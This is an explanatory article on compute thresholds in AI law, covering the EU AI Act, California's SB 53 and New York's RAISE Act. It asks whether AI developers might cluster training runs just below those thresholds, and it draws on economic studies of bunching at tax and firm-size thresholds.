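# Bunching of AI training runs just below regulatory compute thresholds

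## Training compute and the laws that use it as a trigger

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of computation above which a law places extra requirements on an AI model or the company that trained it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations, and SB 53, a Californian law of 2025, has one of 10^26. Tax and company law also use thresholds, and some people and firms stay just on the side that costs them less, which economists call bunching. AI developers could do the same by training a model with slightly less computation than the threshold. They might then hold back capability that a later gain in efficiency or a change in the rule would let them use. Whether they do either depends on the details of the laws, especially which operations count towards the total and what a developer must do once it exceeds the threshold.

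### Estimating training compute

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its predictions depend on a very long list of numbers, called parameters. A training run sets these numbers by passing trillions of tokens through the network, comparing each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce the error. This main run is called pre-training. Shorter stages usually follow, such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

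Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run, each one an addition or multiplication. It differs from the speed of a chip, which engineers quote in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled.

A short formula gives a good estimate for most language models. For each token, the network multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. That is the forward pass, and it yields the prediction. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much, so four more. With N parameters and D training tokens, the total is

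C ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's training compute was nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's. By the same formula, Meta could have stayed below the EU's threshold by training a model of the same size on less than about 4.1 trillion tokens, or by using all 15.6 trillion tokens on a model with fewer than about 107 billion parameters.

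The formula assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which route each token through only part of the network, so N must be the number of parameters active per token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active per token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The active count gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Mistakenly using the full count would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

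A second method, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes alongside the first, calculates compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. In one of the guidelines' examples, a language model took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half of peak speed, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same speed, 10,000 of these chips would need a little over three weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and nearly eight months to reach 10^26.

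### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, especially whether it can do serious harm, but no one can test that directly until the model exists. Compute can be known sooner, because a developer has to reserve the chips and the money before a large run begins. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives further reasons for using compute. Every model needs it for training, it can be measured as a single number, and an authority can check it afterwards. A frontier run also costs many millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms without having to exempt them by name.

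Outsiders can do some of the checking. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Commission's research centre, discusses comparing the two kinds of estimate, protecting whistleblowers, and monitoring large clusters of chips for undeclared runs. If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of data, an outsider can get a rough figure from the formula alone.

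Training compute is used as a proxy for capability, which is in turn used as a proxy for risk. The evidence linking compute to capability comes from scaling laws, which are measured regularities showing that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and parameters increase together. Practical abilities improve less evenly. During the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring rather than from the models. But according to the journal article, all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, since a sum is either correct or not.

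The second step is weaker because two models trained with equal compute can differ in how dangerous they are, and because methods improve, so a given amount of compute yields more capability each year. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but defends it as the most suitable criterion at present. The journal article recommends using a threshold as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny, with a way to update the number. The laws differ in how closely they match this recommendation.

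### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, in two tiers. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose, and so falls into at least the lower tier, if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Its provider, roughly the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name, must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

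The upper tier is for models "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (official online text as of 27 July 2026), a model enters this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model also enters if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

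A provider whose model crosses the threshold takes on four further groups of duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It must evaluate the model using standardised protocols, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement unit), and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. Open-source providers also lose their exemptions from preparing technical documentation and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing an EU representative.

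Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan large runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate compute before pre-training starts and to give notice within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. The notice must give the compute figure to two significant digits and explain how the provider calculated it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold is supposed to keep tracking the total throughout the model's life, since later training by the same provider adds to it.

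A provider may try to rebut the presumption by arguing, with its notice, that the model exceptionally lacks high-impact capabilities, and may submit benchmark results or forecasts as evidence. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the upper-tier duties apply while the Commission considers the case. Safety measures are not grounds for exemption, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to manage. The Commission will, however, consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider has a better case for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 than for one at 8 × 10^25.

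The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the data, compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools, and market reach. Under the annex, reach is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A provider must wait at least six months after designation before asking for a reassessment.

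These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The threshold has not changed, although Article 51 tells the Commission to amend it when necessary to keep pace with better algorithms and hardware. The Commission would do so through a delegated act, which it adopts itself but which Parliament or the member states' Council can block. By 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, and the computer scientist Yoshua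 Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In February 2026, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later the Commission had still made no commitment, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

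A larger reform left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records the adoption of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The consolidated Article 51 that followed still has the same figure, and no delegated act is known to have changed it by December 2026. The guidelines treat "high-impact capabilities" as a standard that rises as the best models improve, but the figure that triggers the presumption is still the one negotiators chose in 2023.

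### The United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which specialists look for dangerous abilities. The order did not require any particular result in those tests. It allowed the Commerce Department to change the thresholds. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the federal thresholds.

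California's legislature tried to go further with SB 1047, which defined the models it covered partly by a compute threshold, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks, by having companies design and disclose their own safety practices and giving public bodies the means to check the companies' claims.

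SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, and a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against certain employees who report dangers.

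The heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both tests. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, disclose summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. It faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A small company that passes 10^26 therefore takes on only the lighter duties, and any company that stays below 10^26 takes on none, however high its revenue.

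Only a new statute can change California's definitions, including the compute threshold, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself. California's Department of Technology must give the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027, and further recommendations every year after that. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed a threshold one-tenth of California's.

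New York and Illinois have since followed California. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The act keeps the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the Illinois law with the other two as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

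### Presumptions, reporting duties and caps

The EU, California and New York laws let a developer train as large a model as it likes, but a developer that crosses the threshold has to do compliance work and make disclosures, and is exposed to penalties.

Executive Order 14110 only required companies to tell the government what they were doing, and they could then carry on. Crossing the EU's threshold creates a presumption that shifts the burden of proof to the company and brings duties well beyond reporting. California's threshold is part of a definition, so a developer that uses 1.01 × 10^26 operations cannot escape the law by arguing that its model is harmless, and no official can designate a model trained with 0.99 × 10^26. A company planning a training run therefore faces heavier duties above the European threshold than above the Californian one, but the size of the run is a less certain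 guide to whether the European duties will apply.

| Rule | Line | What counts | Duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Pre-training, fine-tuning, private synthetic data, and other compute that adds to capability | Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological sequence models | Compute used in training, with no list of stages | Reports on training plans, security and red-team results |
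| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, a public safety framework and risk summaries |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations, with a $500 million revenue test | Close to California's definition | Public safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |

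### What counts towards the total

Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run. There is no agreed standard for what to count, and as developers use more compute in later stages, estimates that omit those stages fall further below the full total. SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with the original run. It does not mention synthetic data, which is text that a model generates for use in training.

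The EU's rule is wider. A recital of the Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, refers to the cumulative compute used before deployment across all activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The guidelines set a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to capability, including at least every operation that goes directly into updating parameters. They don't list reinforcement learning separately, but its updates plainly fall under that rule, and the attempts that the model generates for scoring look much like private synthetic data. For such data, the provider must also count the compute used for discarded output. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. Numerical precision does not affect the count, so a developer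 cannot lower its total by switching to lower-precision arithmetic.

The exclusions are just as important for providers close to the threshold. They may leave out compute used for evaluations and red-teaming, for synthetic data that anyone can access, for failed experiments and research that produced only knowledge, and for auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning. They may also leave out the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

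That last exclusion can be large. Suppose a developer trains a parent model of 400 billion parameters with 10^26 FLOP, uses it to generate a trillion tokens of private training text, and then trains a smaller model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the text takes only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, or about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model's total is then 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold because it leaves out the parent's training compute, itself ten times the threshold. If the smaller model matched the most advanced ones, the Act would still cover it, but the Commission would not be alerted to it by the compute figure.

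Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that limit would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for one without, a third of the relevant legal threshold in each case. A company that exceeds the limit with a systemic-risk model takes on the upper-tier duties itself. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large today and describes the rule as forward-looking.

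The one-third rule does not help a developer that extends its own model, because the guidelines treat everything from the start of pre-training onwards as one model with one running total. It does appear to leave a gap between separate companies. If one firm releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total exceeds 10^25, but the second firm does not normally become a provider because it has used less than a third of the original amount. The Commission's remedy would be designation. California's vetoed SB 1047 set a fixed amount instead of a fraction, so that fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have turned it into a new one.

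Even with the list settled, the total is an estimate. The guidelines accept any method that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, as long as the provider documents its assumptions. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith could have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. Near the threshold, the choice of method, whether honest or not, can decide which side a model falls on.

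For now the Commission depends heavily on what companies tell it. In November 2026 three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, sent an open letter to EU leaders pointing out that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, starting with compute use and evaluation results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

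## What bunching is and how economists measure it

Bunching means that more cases lie just on the favorable side of a threshold than a smooth distribution would have, because people moved there to avoid the consequences of crossing it. Suppose a developer accurately declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a new model, just below the EU's threshold. The developer may not have had the threshold in mind when it planned the run, since some models would land there even without any law. Counting cases can establish a surplus, but showing that the threshold caused it is harder because other factors produce a similar pattern.

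A preference for round numbers can also cause bunching. Self-employed people in Pakistan tend to report incomes in multiples of 1,000, 5,000 or 50,000 rupees. The country's tax thresholds are round numbers too, so some people would report exactly 500,000 rupees even if it were not a threshold. Researchers can correct for this by measuring the surplus at equally round numbers that are not tax thresholds. The same problem could arise with 10^25, which is a natural target for an engineering team.

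A limit on money or equipment may also happen to fall near the threshold. If several firms each had 10,000 H100 chips reserved for three weeks, each run would use about 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the speed in the Commission's example, regardless of the law. The runs would still bunch at that level if lawmakers moved the threshold.

Few developers can afford the largest training runs, so one would expect fewer models above a high threshold than below it even without bunching. Bunching means that the count just below the threshold is higher than the general trend predicts. The count usually also dips just above the threshold, then returns to the trend.

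### Kinks

At a kink, the cost of each further unit changes, but the total cost does not jump. Most income taxes work this way. If the rate is 20% on income up to $50,000 and 30% on anything above, a person who earns $50,001 pays 30 cents on the last dollar and still pays 20% on the rest. Someone who would have earned $51,000 under a flat 20% tax may decide the last $1,000 is no longer worth the work and stop at $50,000. Someone who would have earned $90,000 may cut back a little but will stay well above the kink.

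In the standard model, a person with earning potential n who faces a tax rate t on each extra dollar earns

z = n × (1 − t)^e

The exponent e is the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage by which a person's income rises when the share they keep of each extra dollar rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.2, everyone in the example who would otherwise have earned between $50,000 and about $51,350 earns $50,000 instead, while an elasticity of zero produces no bunching.

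In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) looked for bunching in US tax returns. He found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers, but only among the self-employed. He also found some at the income where people start to owe income tax. He found none at the other kinks in the schedule, so a change in incentives does not guarantee a visible response.

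Later data show more bunching, though still at few kinks. Mortenson and Whitten (2020), in *Bunching to Maximize Tax Credits*, examined 258 million US returns from 1996 to 2014 and found bunching at seven kinks, nearly all of it at the ones that maximise tax credits. The number of bunchers rose from 134,300 to 866,600 over those years. A count taken soon after a rule begins can understate the eventual response, and all compute thresholds are recent.

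### Notches and optimisation frictions

*Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a review of the field, describes kinks as changes in the slope of a person's choice set and notches as changes in its level. At a notch, the total cost jumps by a lump sum. A compute threshold is a notch because a whole set of duties applies at once when a model's training compute passes 10^25 operations.

The best-known study of notches, Kleven and Waseem's *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (2013), uses Pakistan's income tax, in which each bracket's rate applied to a person's entire income. A self-employed person who earned exactly 500,000 rupees paid 10% and kept 450,000. Earning one more rupee raised the rate to 12.5% and the tax by 12,500 rupees. The person then had to earn about 514,286 rupees to take home 450,000 again.

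No one who can adjust freely should choose an income between those two figures. A person who earns 505,000 rupees could work less, earn 500,000 and take home more. Economists call this a strictly dominated range. If t is the tax rate below the threshold z* and Δt is the increase in the rate, its width is

Δt × z* / (1 − t − Δt) = 0.025 × 500,000 / 0.875 ≈ 14,286 rupees

Some people above the dominated range also bunch at the notch. Someone who would have earned 520,000 rupees takes home slightly more at that income than at 500,000, but may not think the difference is worth the extra work. Unlike a kink, a notch causes bunching even when the elasticity is zero, because everyone in the dominated range gains by moving down.

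In practice, many people stayed in the dominated ranges. According to the account of the study in Waseem's doctoral thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, the number of self-employed people in these ranges was between 51% and 86% of the number expected under a smooth distribution, depending on the notch. For wage earners, it was about 90%.

An optimisation friction is anything that keeps people from making a change that would leave them better off, such as the difficulty of changing jobs or hours, inattention, or misunderstanding of the rules. At most of the notches for the self-employed, staying in the dominated range cost people 2.5% of gross income, so the frictions they faced must have been at least that large. Misunderstanding was part of the reason they stayed. Roughly 15% to 30% of the people in dominated ranges had declared a tax bill that did not match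 their declared income, compared with 5% to 10% of those in the bunching ranges. Almost everyone had left the dominated ranges after three years, although others took their place.

A few of those who stayed may have expected a higher income this year to lead to better pay later, in which case the top of the range is no longer dominated. Kleven and Waseem checked for this by looking only at the lower half of each range, where later gains are least likely to make up for the tax, and found almost the same share of people staying. An AI developer might similarly accept the duties above a threshold to get a better model, so training a model just above 10^25 doesn't prove that the developer made a mistake.

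Despite the frictions, there was sharp bunching below every notch. Among the self-employed, the surplus at the four notches from 300,000 to 600,000 rupees was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number of people a smooth distribution would have put in a 500-rupee bin. Waseem estimates that the surplus would have been two to seven times larger without frictions. But the elasticities behind these responses were small, mostly between 0.05 and 0.25. A notch can produce a large cluster of people who would hardly respond to an ordinary change in tax rates, because reducing their income slightly to get below the notch saves them a lot of tax.

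A 2008 reform allowed a direct comparison of notches and kinks. It let wage earners choose between the notched schedule and one with kinks, which in effect replaced each notch with kinks at other incomes. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, an earlier draft of the study, Kleven and Waseem (2012) found that the clusters at the old notches disappeared. The small clusters that formed at some of the new kinks were not statistically significant.

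### The estimator

To measure bunching, economists must estimate how many people would have been near the threshold if it did not exist. They sort everyone into narrow bins, count the people in each bin, and set aside a window around the threshold that should contain everyone whose position the threshold affected. Then they fit a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the counts outside the window and extend it across the window to estimate what the counts there would have been without the threshold.

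If c is the actual count in a bin and ĉ is the count on the curve, then

excess mass B = sum of (c − ĉ) over the bins in the window below the threshold

missing mass M = sum of (ĉ − c) over the bins in the window above it

The lower end of the window is usually easy to see because the excess mass is sharp, but the upper end is harder because the missing mass fades out gradually. Kleven and Waseem start with an upper end close to the threshold and move it outwards, refitting the curve each time, until the missing mass equals the excess mass. They match the two because everyone extra below the threshold must have come from above it.

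The invented counts below are for a notch at 500,000 rupees. Outside the window of 490,000 to 530,000, the counts fall by exactly five per bin, so a straight line fits them.

| Income (thousand rupees) | Actual count | Count on the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 460–470 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 470–480 | 145 | 145 | 0 |
| 480–490 | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| 490–500 | 225 | 135 | +90 |
| 500–510 | 80 | 130 | −50 |
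| 510–520 | 95 | 125 | −30 |
| 520–530 | 110 | 120 | −10 |
| 530–540 | 115 | 115 | 0 |
| 540–550 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 550–560 | 105 | 105 | 0 |

If the distribution had only been thinning out, the bins on either side of the notch would have held 135 and 130 people instead of 225 and 80. The excess mass is therefore 225 − 135 = 90 people, and the missing mass is 50 + 30 + 10 = 90. Subtracting 80 from 225 would give 145 and exaggerate the response, because it counts the same movers in both bins.

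Suppose the dominated range is the bin from 500,000 to 510,000. It holds 80 people where the line gives 130, so about 61.5% of those who should have moved did not. The other 38.5% responded, and the excess mass was 90. If the same share responded throughout the affected range, the excess mass without frictions would have been 90 / 0.385, or about 234. At roughly 130 people per bin, that equals 1.8 bins, which implies that people able to adjust freely would have moved down from as much as 18,000 rupees above the notch.

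Matching the two masses would give a wrong estimate if the notch drove some people out altogether, for instance into undeclared work, because they would be missing above the threshold without appearing below it. Kleven and Waseem argue that this hardly affects the counts close to a notch, since someone just above it has little reason to leave when they can drop to the threshold at almost no loss. The comparable case for AI is a developer that trains a large model and keeps it off the European market.

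The result also depends on the researcher's choices. In another chapter of his thesis, on Pakistani companies, Waseem reports how one estimate of bunching changes with the method. It is 3.92 with a fourth-order polynomial and 6.05 with a sixth-order one. With one bin left out on each side of the threshold it is 1.83, with four it is 4.44, and with five it is 2.23. All of these estimates show bunching, but the amount varies widely. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, found that the standard methods gave false positives too often in simulations with household incomes and overstated bunching among charities.

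Small samples make these problems worse. Kleven and Waseem had about 4 million tax returns but left out the highest notches for wage earners because too few people earned that much for the counts to be reliable. There are far fewer AI models near any compute threshold than there were taxpayers near those notches.

### Real and reporting responses

A taxpayer can get below a threshold by earning less (a real response) or by declaring less (a reporting response). Both produce the same cluster in the tax returns. Saez found that only the self-employed, who have more scope to misreport, bunched at the tax credit's first kink, and that a simple model of tax evasion could account for this.

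Researchers can sometimes separate real responses from misreporting by comparing declared figures with a source that is harder to manipulate. Pakistani employers also report wages to the tax authority, so Kleven and Waseem compared bunching in those reports with bunching in the taxable income that wage earners declared. They concluded that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real.

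Another approach is to find a threshold that changes one incentive but barely affects the other. *Production vs Revenue Efficiency With Limited Tax Capacity* (Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2014) uses Pakistan's minimum tax, under which a company owes the larger of a tax on its profits and a tax on its turnover. For most companies in an early version of the study, which is also in Waseem's thesis, the rates were 35% of profits and 0.5% of turnover. The two taxes are equal when profits are 1.43% of turnover. Above that point, a company saves 35 rupees in tax by inventing 100 rupees of costs. Below it, invented costs save nothing because the tax depends only on turnover. The incentive to produce and sell is nearly the same on both sides.

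Companies clustered tightly at 1.43%. The cluster was absent in 2008, when the government had removed the turnover tax, and it was at 2.86% in 2010, after the turnover tax rate had doubled. Companies that paid a lower profit tax clustered at 2.5%, where their own two tax bills were equal. Because the cluster moved with the tax rules, a taste for round numbers or a coincidental limit would not explain it. Real changes in output could explain it only if elasticities were between 15 and 133, which is far too high to be credible. The clustering was therefore mostly due to misreporting, with an estimated change in evasion of roughly 15% to 67% of profits.

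AI developers have both options too. A developer can stop a run early or train a smaller model. It can also train as planned and declare a lower total, for example by choosing the lower of two estimates that both fall within the Commission's 30% margin, or by counting some of the work as research. Only the real response, using less compute, makes the model less capable, so a cluster of declared figures below 10^25 would not by itself show that developers had cut back their training.

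### The dispute over the size of the response

Even with accurate data and a clear cluster, it is hard to tell how far people moved. The estimator relies on an approximation:

excess mass ≈ (people per unit of income without the threshold) × (distance that the threshold draws people from)

If there are 300 extra people at a kink, they might have come from a 3,000-rupee range just above it that held 100 people per thousand rupees, or from a 1,000-rupee range that held 300 per thousand. The second case implies a much smaller elasticity, but the tax returns would look the same. No one can observe how many people were originally in that range, because they are the ones who moved.

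Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, turned this into a formal objection. They proved that for a schedule with a kink, any positive elasticity is consistent with the whole observed distribution of incomes if the distribution of people's preferences about earning is unrestricted. To illustrate, they built three smooth preference distributions that produce identical incomes with elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. On this view, fitting a polynomial only assumes that the missing part of the distribution has the same shape as the rest.

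Defenders of the method had argued that the assumption causes little error at a small kink, because almost any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a short enough stretch. Blomquist and colleagues reply that this is circular. The length of the stretch depends on the elasticity, so economists can't know that it is short without already knowing the elasticity they are trying to estimate.

Blomquist and colleagues also showed how much the assumption matters, using data similar to those Saez used for American married couples in the 1960s. Saez's preferred estimate of the elasticity at the kink where tax begins was 0.170, with a window of $1,500 on either side. They assumed only that the hidden part of the preference distribution stayed between its heights at the two edges of the window. Under that assumption, the elasticity could be anywhere from 0.036 to 0.144 with a window of $1,000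 on either side, and anywhere from zero to 1.516 with a window of $4,000.

The critique leaves mostly intact the evidence that people respond at all. If preferences are smoothly distributed, a cluster at a kink means the elasticity is above zero. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) makes the same point for both kinks and notches. Finding out whether developers bunch below a compute threshold therefore requires weaker assumptions than estimating how much compute they gave up.

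Several economists have tried to estimate the elasticity with milder assumptions. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, accept that a kink alone cannot give the elasticity. They limit how steeply the hidden distribution can rise or fall, which yields a range of possible elasticities. They also use other facts about taxpayers to predict where each would have been without the kink. For married, self-employed recipients of the US tax credit, Saez's method gives 0.77, while their most cautious lower limit is 0.48 and their estimate using taxpayers' characteristics is 0.55. For unmarried self-employed people, the methods roughly agree, so the choice of assumption matters little. They recommend running all the methods and trusting results that hold across them.

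Economists also disagree about whether notches avoid the problem. Bertanha and colleagues show that a notch can identify the elasticity, because the width of the empty stretch above it shows how far people were willing to move. Blomquist and colleagues reply that this works only under a particular model of preferences, and that real data rarely contain an empty stretch. The Pakistani data had none, but Kleven and Waseem still produced estimates by attributing the people in the dominated range to frictions and assuming that frictions were equally common a little further up.

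The elasticity may be unnecessary for some purposes. Moore, an economist who studies changes to tax brackets, argues that researchers can use the amount of bunching directly to predict how certain reforms will affect revenue.

The most convincing remedy is to observe the distribution without the threshold, either before the rule began or in a place without it. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* proposes using such a distribution to test the assumed shape. In a 2017 version of their paper, Blomquist and colleagues show that differences between tax schedules can identify the elasticity if preferences do not change between schedules. That condition is hard to meet for AI. The largest training runs were growing quickly before any compute threshold took effect, so earlier model sizes are a poor guide to what developers would have trained later without one.

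## How firms behave at other regulatory thresholds

Long before AI laws, governments set regulatory thresholds based on number of employees, revenue, stock market value and the fuel economy of cars. Crossing one often brings duties similar to those in AI laws, such as disclosures, outside audits and closer inspection. Firms have bunched below many of these thresholds in different ways. Some seem to have stayed smaller, and many misreported their size. American companies lowered the number the law measured without otherwise changing their business.

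### French companies at 50 employees

In the 2000s, a French company that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, an elected staff body with its own budget and paid time for its members. The company also needed a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme, and had to report its employment contracts to the labour ministry every month. These duties made the threshold a notch, like a compute threshold.

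Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used French tax returns from 1995 to 2007, covering about 2.2 million firms a year, and focused on some 200,000 manufacturers. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. In France, there were unusually many firms with about 46 to 49 employees and unusually few with between 50 and about 59. Above that size, the number fell smoothly again, but from a lower level, as if every firm above the threshold had shrunk a little.

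They worked out what the rules must cost firms to produce this pattern. Their main estimate is a 2.3% tax on the wages of every employee in a firm above the threshold, minus a fixed amount worth 0.941 of one worker's annual wage. For a firm that hires its 50th employee, the cost jumps from zero to

50 × 0.023 − 0.941 ≈ 0.21 of one worker's annual wage

and then rises by 0.023 of a wage with each further employee. At the average wage in their data, the jump is a little under €7,000 a year. The estimated tax ranges from 0.7% to 5.9% depending on how quickly they assume a firm's returns diminish as it grows. For the whole economy, they put the loss at 3.4% of GDP if wages can only partly adjust and 1.3% if they can adjust fully.

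These findings all depend on the number of employees that firms declared on their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recalculated that number from social security records for 2002 to 2015, and the spike at 49 disappeared. These records are hard to falsify because employers file them for each worker, usually through certified payroll software.

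Many firms declared the wrong number of employees even far from the threshold, where they had nothing to gain. But the share that declared too few rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were unusually likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 exactly two, and so on, which put them at 49. Some firms with more than 70 employees also declared 49.

French firms ran almost no risk by declaring a false number of employees. The tax authority did not generally use the number to calculate tax, so it had no reason to check it or penalise errors. The labour code used a different measure, full-time equivalents over many months, which neither employees nor outside unions had the information to calculate. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) explain in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* that a union looking for companies that ought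 to have a works council could usually see only the declared figure. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when declared size reached 50, but did not jump at 50 full-time equivalents, although that was the legal threshold.

Even an honest count could be disputed. In one profit-sharing case, the works council's auditor calculated that a firm had 50.31 employees in November 2004, while the employer's auditor got 49.98. France's highest civil court accepted the higher figure in 2017, eight years after the workers sued. The auditors' counts differed by less than 1%, whereas the European Commission accepts compute estimates that are off by up to 30%.

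Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and doubted that it explained much. They pointed to the large number of French inspectors and to signs that firms near the threshold really did adjust, by investing more per worker and having employees work about 3.6% longer hours. They also got similar cost estimates from social security data, because those estimates depend mainly on there being fewer firms at all sizes above 50 employees, and much less on the spike.

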